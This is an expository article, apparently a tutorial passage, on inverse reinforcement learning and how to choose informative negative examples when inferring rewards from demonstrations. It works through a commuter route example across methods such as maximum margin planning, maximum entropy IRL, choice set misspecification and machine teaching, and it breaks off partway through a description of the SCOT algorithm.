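# Constructing informative negative examples for learning rewards from demonstrations

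## Background: learning a reward from what people do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations, which are recordings of someone performing a task. A reward function assigns a number to each thing the performer does, with higher numbers for better actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, and a program searches, mostly by trial and error, for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell (2000) were the first to state the inverse problem formally, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

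A demonstration records what a person did and implies many more things they could have done but didn't. Some of these alternatives can serve as negative examples, meaning actions or whole courses of action that the learner treats as wrong. Most would make poor negative examples, because they were nearly as good as the chosen action or because nobody would have considered them.

People use IRL because good reward functions are hard to write by hand. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging onto a busy freeway. A designer might give the car +1 whenever it brings its speed closer to the traffic's and −1 whenever it does the opposite. But this reward leaves out how much room to keep in front and behind, and the designer has to tune it again for each such omission.

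A simpler alternative is to copy the demonstrator's actions directly. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) calls this behavioural cloning and distinguishes it from learning the hidden objective. Learning the objective is attractive because it can, at least in principle, guide behaviour in situations nobody demonstrated. The largest published application of reward learning that Rawat and Rust (2026) know of, in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

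### The drive home

A commuter driving home is a convenient small example. The *state* is everything relevant about the present moment, such as which junction the car has reached and how heavy the traffic is. The *actions* are the available turns. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that results from following a policy. A *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory.

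A *Markov decision process* consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward R(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the car reached that state.

Most of the theory assumes that the reward is linear in a list of *features*, which are measurable properties of a state and action:

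R(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + w₂φ₂(s,a) + … + wₖφₖ(s,a)

Here φ is the list of features and w is a list of weights, one for each feature. The learner usually knows φ and has to find w. For the commuter, let the features be minutes spent, schools passed at closing time, and one-way streets entered against the traffic, and let the true weights be −1, −2 and −50. At one junction the driver has three ways home:

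| Way home | Minutes | Schools | Wrong-way streets | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road (chosen) | 12 | 0 | 0 | −12 |
| Side street | 11 | 1 | 0 | −13 |
| One-way street, against traffic | 8 | 0 | 1 | −58 |

Two further quantities come up constantly. The *action value* Q(s,a) is the total reward that the driver can expect after taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible from then on. It satisfies

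Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ·E[max Q(s′,a′)]

where s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and E stands for the average over what might happen. In the table there is no discounting and no chance involved, so the last column gives the Q of each first turn.

The *feature expectation* μ(π) of a policy π is the average discounted total of each feature along the trajectories it produces. The middle three columns show the feature expectations of three simple policies. Because the reward is linear, the expected reward of any policy is w·μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same expected reward whatever the weights are. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses this fact to learn a policy that performs nearly as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's unknown reward, even though the algorithm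 may never recover that reward.

### Why demonstrations leave the reward open

IRL looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour makes sense. In the strictest version, the behaviour must be optimal, meaning that in every state the Q-value of the demonstrator's action is at least as high as that of every other action. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) studies the whole set of rewards that pass a test of this kind, and this set is very large.

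The set of rewards that fit the demonstrations always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, under which all three ways home tie. Ng and Russell noticed this at the outset. Ruling out the zero reward by hand doesn't help much. Lazzati and colleagues point out that another trivial reward is always available, which gives 0 to whatever the demonstrator did and −1 to everything else, and it also fits perfectly. It amounts to treating every unchosen action as a negative example of equal weight, so the side street past the school is rated as bad as driving into oncoming traffic.

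The linear form narrows the possible rewards, but many still fit the demonstration. If the weight on minutes is fixed at −1, the main road is the best way home as long as the school weight is −1 or lower and the wrong-way weight is −4 or lower, since the one-way street saves four minutes. Any pair of weights within these limits explains the demonstration equally well. For example, a learner could set the wrong-way penalty to 4.5 or 5,000 without contradicting the data.

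Some of this freedom is harmless. Doubling every weight changes no decision, and neither does *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. With no discounting, this is like giving the driver 5 points for reaching a bridge and taking them back on leaving it, so every complete trip home keeps its place in the ranking. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) focus instead on the many rewards that are compatible with the demonstrations but disagree about the best policy, perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached.

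In the commuter's case, suppose the learner gets the school weight right but sets the wrong-way penalty at 4.5. It drives home correctly every day until roadworks close the main road. The side street now scores −13 and the one-way street −12.5, so the learner turns into oncoming traffic. The ambiguity therefore matters to someone who wants a reward that works under new conditions, while someone who only wants to reproduce the commute on unchanged roads can follow Abbeel and Ng and ignore it.

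More data of the same kind won't settle which reward explains a person's behavior. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) identifies the rewards that remain indistinguishable even with infinite data, for several data sources including demonstrations. Watching the same person under different conditions does help. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in the two.

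*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a procedure that picks the environment for the next demonstration. The procedure learned equally transferable rewards from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods. But somebody has to be able to rearrange the environment and bring the demonstrator back. To learn how bad wrong-way driving is, they would also need to make driving the wrong way down the one-way street strongly tempting. A well-chosen negative example might supply some of the same information without this setup.

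### The softmax choice model

So far the commuter has been perfect, and real people aren't. If the driver takes the side street one Tuesday, no reward with a strict preference for the main road passes the optimality test any more. Most current methods therefore assume that people choose better actions more often, but not always:

P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,a′))

with the sum running over all the actions a′ available in state s. This is the *softmax* or *Boltzmann-rational* model, and Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, describes it as the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning. (Many methods use a slightly different Q, which allows for the person's future choices being noisy as well.)

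The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, the commuter chooses at random, taking each of the three ways home a third of the time. At β = 1, the commuter takes the main road on about 73% of trips and the side street on about 27%. At β = 5, the main road's share rises above 99%, and as β grows without limit, the model approaches perfect choice.

The noise has more than one explanation. As Rawat and Rust explain, economists derived the same formula decades ago by assuming that people choose perfectly, but partly for reasons the observer can't see. On that account, the Tuesday detour had a reason, perhaps an errand, whereas much of the IRL literature treats it as a mistake. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) offers a third justification, that softmax is the least committal (maximum-entropy) distribution for a person who does acceptably well on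 average. The formula is the same in each case, but an unchosen action means something slightly different under each explanation.

β also has no meaning apart from the scale of the reward. Halve all the weights and double β, and every probability stays where it was, so choices reveal only the product of the two, as Pitis notes. Once a designer has fixed the scale, a wrong β does damage. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that setting it too high is particularly harmful, which makes sense, because a learner that takes a careless driver for a near-perfect one has to find a reason in the reward for every slip. And a constant β can't represent someone who is still finding their way around. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) has to add a separate assumption that the person's estimates improve with time.

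The softmax model removes part of the ambiguity. The all-zero reward now predicts that the commuter picks at random, and a few weeks of trips would refute that. The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the gap in Q:

P(a|s) / P(b|s) = exp(β(Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)))

At β = 1, a year of commutes that split 73 to 27 therefore implies a reward gap of 1 between the main road and the side street. With the weight on minutes fixed, the school weight is then −2.

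However, this recovers only the differences between Q-values, which mix immediate reward with the value of everything that follows. Rawat and Rust demonstrate the problem by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often people choose it. This reward reproduces people's behaviour exactly, but it is generally not their actual reward, because the number for a single turn also includes the value of all the later driving. If the road network changes, predictions based on it can fail.

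Under this model, demonstrations are also least informative about the worst actions. With a wrong-way penalty of 20 and β = 1, the commuter would take the one-way street about once in 12 million trips. With a penalty of 5,000, the commuter would never take it. No realistic set of recordings can distinguish these two penalties, so demonstrations let us estimate small preferences fairly well but give almost no information about the size of large penalties.

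Another weakness of softmax is that it treats every item on the list of alternatives as a separate option, even when some are near-duplicates. Pitis describes a language model choosing among 11 equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. Softmax gives those ten a combined probability of about 91%. This matters to anyone who builds such lists, because the number of near-duplicates affects what the learner expects people to choose, and therefore the reward it infers. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue more generally that any simple model of how behaviour relates to reward will be wrong in practice, and that researchers should establish how much error is tolerable.

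### Positive, negative and unlabelled examples

A *positive example* is one that the learner takes to be right. In IRL, the demonstrated actions are usually the positive examples. A *negative example* is one that somebody has marked as wrong or that the learner has inferred to be wrong. An *unlabelled example* is one that has not been classified as positive or negative.

Demonstrations don't show why a person didn't choose an action. Suppose a driver passes three turns, which the data records only as turns not taken. One leads to a side street that was a reasonable alternative, only slightly worse than the chosen route. Another cuts through a supermarket car park and may never have occurred to the driver, in which case its absence from the recordings is no evidence that the driver dislikes it. The third leads the wrong way down a one-way street and would have been a serious mistake.

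The same distinction arises in *set expansion*, a simpler problem in which a program is given a few members of a category, called seeds, and must find the rest. For example, a program given Paris, Cairo and Tokyo might try to list the world's capitals. The seeds fit "large cities" just as well, but marking Sydney, a large city that isn't a capital, as a negative example rules out that reading. Testing which negative examples help is easier in set expansion because each item is either in the category or not, with no later consequences to work through.

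### Which alternatives to single out

Suppose the drive home passes 20 junctions with three possible turns at each. One recorded trip then leaves 40 turns unchosen, and there are about 3.5 billion other possible sequences of turns, nearly all of them absurd. Labelling every alternative negative leads back to the trivial reward of 0 and −1, and drawing a few at random would mostly produce trips that any half-trained learner already rejects.

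What the learner needs is an *informative negative*, one that changes the inferred reward in a way that the positive examples did not. In the commuter's case that would be something that pushes the wrong-way penalty well past 4.5. Armstrong put the difficulty as a question in *Goal completion*, asking what makes one particular negative example special when every demonstration already implies so many. Answering it in practice takes several steps:

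1. Read what the demonstrations already imply about the actions people passed over, including which options they were really choosing among.
2. Choose a criterion for which of those actions would teach the learner most.
3. Obtain candidates that meet the criterion, by deriving them from the demonstrations, asking people for them, or generating them automatically.
4. Train the reward on the candidates together with the demonstrations.
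5. Test the result, which includes finding acceptable actions that ended up with a negative label and checking that the learner does better with the negative examples than without them.

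## Reading the unchosen actions already in the demonstrations

When the commuter takes the main road, a learner can infer that the commuter thought no other way home was better. This comparison is weak, because it doesn't show how much worse the side street or the one-way street is, or whether either is worse at all. (With a linear reward, each such comparison rules out all the weights on one side of a plane.) An unchosen action is therefore only implicitly negative, and calling it bad takes further evidence. This is why some methods treat unchosen actions as unlabelled.

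Even the weak inference requires that the driver knew of the alternative, weighed it correctly, and was trying to get home rather than show somebody the way. When all of that is true, the inference is still less reliable if the two options are nearly equal.

### Near-ties and disasters

Take a state with three actions whose Q-values are 10, 9.9 and 0. The first two are nearly tied and the third is a disaster. Suppose a learner already holds these values, assumes the softmax model with β = 1, and then sees the demonstrator take the best action once. The log-probability of that observation is

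log P(a) = βQ(a) − log Σ exp(βQ(a′))

Its derivative is β(1 − P(a)) with respect to the value of the chosen action and −βP(b) with respect to the value of any unchosen action b. A learner that follows this gradient raises the chosen value and lowers each unchosen value in proportion to the probability it had given that action:

| Action | Value | Probability | Push after one observation |
|---|---|---|---|
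| Best (chosen) | 10 | 0.525 | +0.475 |
| Near-tie | 9.9 | 0.475 | −0.475 |
| Disaster | 0 | 0.00002 | −0.00002 |

The nearly tied action receives almost all of the downward push, about 20,000 times as much as the disastrous one. A single demonstration therefore lowers the estimated reward of a good action the most.

More demonstrations correct this. The demonstrator takes the near-tie on about 47.5% of occasions, and each time the learner raises its value by 0.525. Over a hundred observations, these increases cancel the decreases from the occasions when the demonstrator takes another action. In general, the average change in an action's value is β times the difference between how often the demonstrator takes it and how often the learner predicts they will, so the values stop changing once the predictions match the observed frequencies.

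Repeated observations also help when the learner wrongly rates a disaster highly. Suppose it starts by rating the disaster at 9.9, the same as the near-tie. The first observation then lowers both by 0.322. Over the following weeks the near-tie recovers, because the demonstrator keeps taking it, while the disaster keeps falling. But each observation lowers the disaster less as its value falls, by only about 0.0035 at a value of 5 and by almost nothing at 0.

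So demonstrations quickly correct the rating of an alternative that the learner overrates, but they barely change the rating of one it already rates as unlikely. This is why the demonstrations couldn't determine the size of the wrong-way penalty.

### Options the demonstrator never considered

The softmax formula has a sum in its denominator, and somebody has to decide what goes into it. *Reward-rational choice* is a general framework for this, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan proposed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. It treats many kinds of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, including demonstrations, comparisons, pushing a robot away and switching it off. The model has two parts. The *choice set* C contains everything the person could have done, and the *grounding function* ψ translates each option c into one or more trajectories ξ, so that the learner can work out a reward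 for it. The probability of a choice under a reward with parameters θ is then

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β·E[r(ξ)]) / Σ exp(β·E[r(ξ′)])

where ξ comes from ψ(c), ξ′ comes from ψ(c′), and the sum runs over every c′ in C. The learner starts with a prior over θ and updates it by Bayes' rule.

When a person compares two trajectories, the learner knows the choice set, but a demonstration shows only the option the person took, so the learner must assume the rest. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all they noticed. A cheaper packet with more peanuts was on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

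The same thing can happen on the drive home. Suppose the cut through the supermarket car park takes 10 minutes and passes no school, so it scores −10 under the true weights and beats the main road, but the driver has never thought of it. If the learner includes this route in the choice set, it can account for the route's absence from the recordings only by inferring that the driver dislikes car parks. The true car-park penalty is zero, but the learner needs a penalty of about 7.6 to give a 50% chance of seeing no cut-throughs in 250 trips.

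People also interpret demonstrations by comparing them with alternatives they have in mind. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied people learning a robot's reward by watching it. In one example, a delivery robot takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud. A viewer who imagines the robot going straight through will infer that the reward penalizes mud, but not by how much. The viewer may then expect a four-step detour the next time mud is in the way. If the robot goes straight through instead, the contrast with that expectation gives the viewer an upper limit on the penalty. In a user study, choosing demonstrations with people's likely expectations in mind improved their predictions on hard tests but worsened them on easy ones.

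### Mistakes

Sometimes the driver knows all the options and still picks a worse one. Softmax allows for occasional slips like the Tuesday detour, but it assumes that worse slips are rarer and that slips don't all point the same way. A driver who wrongly believes that the side street is closed will avoid it every day. More recordings won't reveal the error, and the learner will attribute the avoidance to the school. Freedman and colleagues note that people often depart from optimal choice in systematic ways like this. Consistent avoidance is therefore stronger evidence of either a false belief or a real dislike, but the demonstrations alone can't separate the two.

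### Demonstrations meant to teach

A person who knows that someone is learning from them may deliberately choose an action that scores worse. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this as a game between a human who knows the reward and a robot that doesn't, in which both receive the human's reward.

In their smallest example, the human moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Making two staples is the best first move on its own, worth 1.02 compared with 1.00 for one of each. But a robot that sees two staples will infer a clear preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. A robot that sees one of each will make 50 of each, worth 50, so the human gives up 0.02 on the first move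 and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

In the best joint strategy, the human makes one paperclip and one staple whenever the value of a paperclip is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Someone who cared only about the immediate reward would do so only at exactly 0.5. A robot that mistook the human for such a person would wrongly conclude that two staples were no better than one of each, so even the weak comparative reading of an unchosen action fails here.

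Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a grid navigation task with 500 randomly drawn rewards. In their illustrated example, a demonstrator that only maximised reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where that spot was, whereas a demonstrator that planned to be instructive visited both good areas. Across the 500 rewards, the robot did better with instructive demonstrations on every measure, including how much reward it lost by acting on what it had learned.

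The robot in this experiment used an ordinary IRL algorithm, which did not account for the possibility that the demonstrator was teaching. This did no harm because the demonstrator had chosen its actions with the robot's algorithm in mind. Both demonstrators were programs, though, and human teachers may misjudge what a learner will infer from their actions. The paper predicts that experienced users will teach in this way. Designers would then have recordings in which some of the rejected actions were better than the chosen ones.

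The robot also learned best when it assumed the demonstrator was moderately reliable. It learned nothing from the demonstrations if it assumed the actions were random. If it assumed they were perfect, many different rewards predicted the same path, so the demonstrator could not show which one was right.

### Which alternatives the classic methods use

An IRL algorithm usually can't compare a demonstration with every alternative one by one, so each classic method has its own way of determining which unchosen behaviour counts.

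*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* uses the best alternative action in each state. Among the rewards that make the demonstrator's behaviour optimal, Ng and Russell choose one that maximises

Σ [Q(s,a\*) − max Q(s,a)]

The sum is over states, a\* is the demonstrator's action, and the maximum is over the other actions. The method also has to limit the size of the reward, because doubling every weight would double every gap.

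It makes sense to compare the demonstrator's action with the best alternative, because a reward that ranks the action above the runner-up ranks it above everything else. But this rule gives no credit for ranking the alternatives correctly against each other. In the commuter's case, suppose the weight on minutes is fixed at −1 and the learner has a total penalty of 52 to divide between schools and wrong-way streets. The true penalties are 2 for schools and 50 for wrong-way streets. The rule picks 24.5 and 27.5, so the learner rates the side street exactly as bad as driving into oncoming traffic. It picks this split because both alternatives then score −35.5, which is 23.5 below the main road, and moving any penalty from one to the other would bring one of them closer to the main road's score.

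The alternatives in this method are also rather odd, since each takes one different action and then returns to the original policy. Lee and colleagues point out that this can produce trajectories that make no sense under any reward, such as one in which a robot carefully avoids the mud and then walks through it later. Single-action alternatives take little compute, and longer deviations often add only redundant constraints. But the single-action alternatives aren't necessarily the options a demonstrator was choosing between.

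Abbeel and Ng compare whole policies instead, and produce the alternatives as they go:

1. Start with a random policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, with length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin t.
3. Stop if t is below a chosen tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for the reward w·φ, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

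Step 2 is the same problem a support vector machine solves to separate two classes of points. The demonstrator's feature expectations carry the label 1, and those of all the earlier policies carry the label −1. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the weights as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from every strategy found so far. Adversarial imitation later used a neural network as the classifier.

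Each new negative example is the best policy under the learner's latest guess at the reward, so it exposes the errors in that guess. The number of rounds needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features. But a label of −1 is weak evidence that a policy is bad, because near the end of its run the algorithm may give that label to policies that perform almost as well as the demonstrator.

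This does no harm if the only goal is a good policy, but the learned weights can still be wrong. In the commuter example, suppose the first random policy takes the one-way street. Compared with it, the demonstrator spends four more minutes on the road and enters one fewer wrong-way street, so step 2 gives weights in the ratio +4 for minutes, 0 for schools and −1 for wrong-way streets. Longer drives score higher under this reward, so the main road, the slowest of the three routes, is best. The next policy therefore matches the demonstrator, and the algorithm stops. It has learned the correct route from a reward with the wrong sign on minutes, the most important feature.

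*Maximum margin planning* adds a way to express how bad each alternative is. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, require the demonstrated path y\* to beat every other path y by a margin that grows with a loss L(y):

w·f(y\*) ≥ w·f(y) + L(y)

where f(y) is the total of each feature along the path. The designer chooses the loss. A simple version counts the places that the path visits and the demonstrator didn't, although Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results with a smoothed version that tolerates paths close to the demonstrated one. That adjustment protects near-ties.

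Training works by finding the strongest competitor after adding the loss to its score:

y′ = argmax [w·f(y) + L(y)]

The learner then moves its weights towards the features of the demonstration and away from those of y′. A penalty on large weights and an allowance for violated margins keep the problem solvable when no reward satisfies every requirement. During training, adding the loss makes bad paths score higher than they otherwise would, so the learner has to adjust the weights to compensate. The search for y′ is an ordinary planning problem, so a fast route planner can do it.

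For the one-way street, the margin condition requires a wrong-way penalty of at least 4 + L. If every wrong route carries a loss of 1, a penalty of 5 is enough. If the designer gives wrong-way driving a loss of 40, the penalty must be at least 44. Ratliff and colleagues suggest that the loss could mark certain actions as poor choices in this way. The reward then reflects the severity of a disaster, but the number comes from the designer, not the demonstration.

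Margins also work badly with imperfect demonstrators. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that often no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and much better than every alternative. This happens, for example, when a driver sometimes takes the side street.

### Maximum entropy and its gradient

The alternative that Ziebart and colleagues proposed counts every trajectory, in proportion to its probability. Many probability distributions over trajectories reproduce the average feature totals seen in the demonstrations. The method picks the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that is least committed to any particular trajectory beyond what those averages require. When actions have certain outcomes, this distribution is

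P(ζ) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(w·f(ζ′))

where ζ is a trajectory and the sum runs over all of them. It is the softmax model again, with whole trajectories as the options and β absorbed into the weights.

To fit the weights, the learner maximises the average log-probability of the m demonstrated trajectories. Taking the logarithm of the formula gives

L(w) = w·f̄ − log Z

where f̄ is the average of f over the demonstrations. The gradient of the first term is f̄. For the second term, differentiate log Z:

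∇ log Z = (1/Z) Σ exp(w·f(ζ)) f(ζ) = Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

Subtracting gives

∇L(w) = f̄ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

The first part of the gradient is the demonstrator's feature totals. The second is the feature totals the learner currently expects from the demonstrator, and it contains all the negative evidence. In this second part, each trajectory pushes the weights away from its own features, weighted by its current probability. The gradient is zero when the learner's expected feature totals match the demonstrator's.

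Suppose the commuter's trips split 73 to 27 between the main road and the side street, and the learner has the right weights on minutes and schools but a wrong-way penalty of only 4.5. It then predicts that the commuter will take the one-way street on 31% of trips. The commuter never does, so the gradient on the wrong-way weight is −0.31 and the penalty rises quickly. At a penalty of 10 the gradient has shrunk to −0.002, and at 20 it is about −0.00000008. The method can learn that wrong-way driving is worse than a side street without a designer specifying this, but the gradient becomes negligible long before the penalty reaches its true value of 50.

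Listing every trajectory would take far too long, since the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by using two passes. The first works backwards from the possible end points and computes how likely each action is in each state. The second works forwards from the start and computes how often the learner expects to visit each state, which is all the gradient requires.

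A softmax over whole trajectories can give the same routes different probabilities than a softmax over individual turns. Suppose there are three equally good routes from A to B, and two begin with the same turn. A softmax over turns splits the probability equally at the first junction, then splits the shared turn's half again, so the routes get 50%, 25% and 25%. A softmax over trajectories gives each route a third. With the turn-by-turn version, a learner may therefore infer a preference from differences that come only from the road layout.

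Ziebart and colleagues compared these approaches on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and the models had to predict the routes of 7,403 trips that they hadn't trained on:

| Model | Average share of route predicted | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
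| Softmax over turns | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over trajectories | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Real taxi drivers are imperfect demonstrators, so the weaker result for maximum margin planning is consistent with the objection to margins. But the differences are modest, and the test measured how well each model predicts ordinary driving, where severe penalties hardly matter.

The formula above is exact only when the outcome of each action is certain. Otherwise, the 2008 method assumes that chance has little effect on behaviour. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, drops this assumption by making each choice depend only on what the person could know at the time. Gleave and Toyer described this version in 2022 as the most popular formulation of IRL.

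In training on the taxi data, Ziebart and colleagues compared each trip with a fixed class of "reasonably good paths" rather than all possible routes, mainly to save computation time and to limit routes that go round in circles. This was an assumption about the choice set, and a different class could have produced different weights. The same concern applies to every method here.

### When the assumed choice set is wrong

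Freedman and colleagues measured how much damage a wrong choice set does. They used four simulated worlds, each a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and varying amounts of lava. The true reward combined a bonus for the goal, a penalty for lava and a small penalty for each step. For each world, they collected every path that would be optimal under at least one possible reward. They then drew two random sets from these paths, one for the options the simulated human really had and one for the options the robot assumed the human had.

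The human then demonstrated the best path in the real set. The robot inferred a reward from that path twice, once using the real set and once using the assumed set, and planned a path with each reward. *Regret* is how much true reward the robot lost by using the assumed set instead of the real one. It can be negative, because a wrong assumption sometimes leads to a better path by luck.

The results depend on whether the best path overall was open to the human, and on how the robot's set differed from the real one. Each row covers 24 simulated cases:

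| Was the best path open to the human? | The robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Left out some real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Added some false options | −0.04 |
| Yes | Did both | −0.001 |
| No | Added some false options | 0.228 |
| No | Did both | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so a wrong choice set usually didn't change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The first two rows are mirror images because swapping the two sets reverses the sign of the regret when the human would pick the same path from either set. The average over all such pairs must therefore be zero. Leaving out options tended to make the robot overconfident in its inferred reward, and adding extra ones tended to make it underconfident.

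The last row is much worse than the others, mostly because of a few terrible cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. The robot can go this wrong when the human's path is the worst one in the robot's set. In one example, the human had only two poor paths available and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set left out the other poor path and contained several shorter paths with less lava. The robot concluded the opposite of the truth, that the human wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible.

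A small, natural bias can also do harm. In a fifth world, the simulated human considered only paths that ended at the goal, as a person might on hearing the word "goal". The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, so it also considered a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. This one extra option led the robot to infer a badly wrong reward, with a regret of 0.666.

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed set. If the robot includes nearly everything the human could have done, it is less likely to leave out the options the human really rejected and end up in the last row of the table. The reason to do this is to avoid those rare disasters, since the apparent benefit in the second row, −0.04, is far too small to distinguish from zero in 24 cases.

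A large set has a drawback too, because it includes more options that the person never considered, like the car park. The average harm from this is 0.228 (fourth row). It can be greater for someone who saw only one option, such as the peanut shopper. The robot's set included everything that shopper had noticed, and the robot still learned the opposite of what the shopper wanted. All of these figures come from simulated people with randomly drawn options, which Freedman and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic, so the order of the rows is more useful than the size of the figures.

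Other remedies rely on detecting that the assumed choice set may be wrong. If the person does something outside the set, it is certainly wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot fall back on a safe default policy. They also propose that the robot look for implausible combinations of choice and choice set, and check with the person before learning from them. In the peanut example, the robot could ask whether the shopper had seen the cheaper packet.

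## Choosing which rejected actions are informative

Even when a learner has a plausible list of the options a demonstrator rejected, it will learn nothing new from most of them. Researchers have proposed several rules for finding the few informative options, and these rules sometimes give different results.

### Likely and disproportionately bad

Armstrong asked what makes one negative example special when every demonstration already implies so many. *Goal completion* bases its answer on how people choose negative examples. A useful one is an action that somebody is likely to choose and that does disproportionate harm compared with the other likely actions. People don't warn a driver against doing 79.99 km/h instead of 80, because the difference is trivial, or against crashing into the White House, killing the president and trying to start a nuclear war, because the driver wasn't going to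 do that anyway.

An action is "likely" if the person giving the example thinks it is. They may expect it to happen by mistake, or think that the learner or other people will want to try it. For example, people may want to drive the wrong way down the one-way street because it saves four minutes.

The warning "Don't do that" is the same whether an action lowers the reward by 5 or by 5,000, so the learner can infer only that the action is probably worse than the mistakes the person didn't bother to mention. Jindal and Roth encountered similar subtleties in set expansion.

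Armstrong gives no formula. One possible formalisation scores each rejected action a by

score(a) = p(a) × L(a)

where p(a) is the probability that the learner would choose a, and L(a) is the true reward it would lose by doing so. Take the learner from earlier that has the right weights on minutes and schools but a wrong-way penalty of 4.5 instead of 50. Under the softmax model with β = 1, if it had to choose between the main road and the side street, it would take the side street 27% of the time and lose 1, for a score of 0.27. Between the main road and the one-way street, it would take the one-way street 38% of the time and lose 46, for a score of 17. Driving at 79.99 km/h scores almost nothing because the loss is tiny.

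Multiplying a loss by its probability gives bad results when the loss is enormous. Suppose a nuclear war would take 40 years of life from each of eight billion people, and a minute of life counts the same as a minute in traffic. The loss is then about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ minutes. Even if the learner has only a one in 10¹⁵ chance of starting the war, the score is 170, ten times that of the one-way street. The formula therefore ranks starting a nuclear war as the more informative example, although Armstrong used that example to illustrate what people don't bother to say.

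A rule closer to Armstrong's wording would discard every action below some probability, perhaps 1%, and rank the rest by loss. The cut-off is arbitrary, but choosing it badly probably does less damage than misjudging the odds of a nuclear war. Either version needs the true loss, so it suits a teacher who knows the reward and is deciding what to show. A learner has to infer the likely size of the loss from the fact that someone gave a warning.

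### Which comparisons narrow down the reward

A geometric criterion needs no estimate of how likely an action is. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that each rejected action a imposes a condition on the weights:

w·(μ(chosen) − μ(a)) ≥ 0

Here μ(a) is the feature expectation of taking a and following the demonstrator's policy afterwards. The weights that satisfy one such condition form a *half-space*, the region on one side of a plane. The weights that satisfy all of these conditions make the demonstrated behaviour optimal.

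For the commuter, the features are minutes, schools and wrong-way streets. The main road minus the side street is (1, −1, 0), and the main road minus the one-way street is (4, 0, −1). With the weight on minutes fixed at −1, these differences give the limits found earlier, a school penalty of at least 1 and a wrong-way penalty of at least 4.

A half-space is *redundant* if the others already imply it. A second wrong-way street that saves only three minutes shows that the penalty is at least 3, which the learner already knew. A street that saves 30 minutes would raise the bound to 30. The most informative rejected action is therefore one that would have been very attractive except for the feature whose penalty the learner is trying to find. (Methods that infer unknown constraints from cheaper rejected plans rely on the same fact.)

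Most comparisons are redundant. Brown and Niekum give an example with one grey cell and five white ones, where a robot can move in four directions and has to reach a corner. The comparisons across all the states reduce to two conditions: white cells have no positive reward, and a grey cell is at least 2.539 times as bad as a white one. A demonstration that starts in the top right corner, where the robot has to go round the grey cell, establishes both conditions. Another demonstration of the same policy, from a different starting cell, establishes the first condition but shows only that grey is no better than white.

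Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), looks for a small set of demonstrations that supplies every condition that matters:

1. Compute the optimal policy and the feature expectation of every action in every state.
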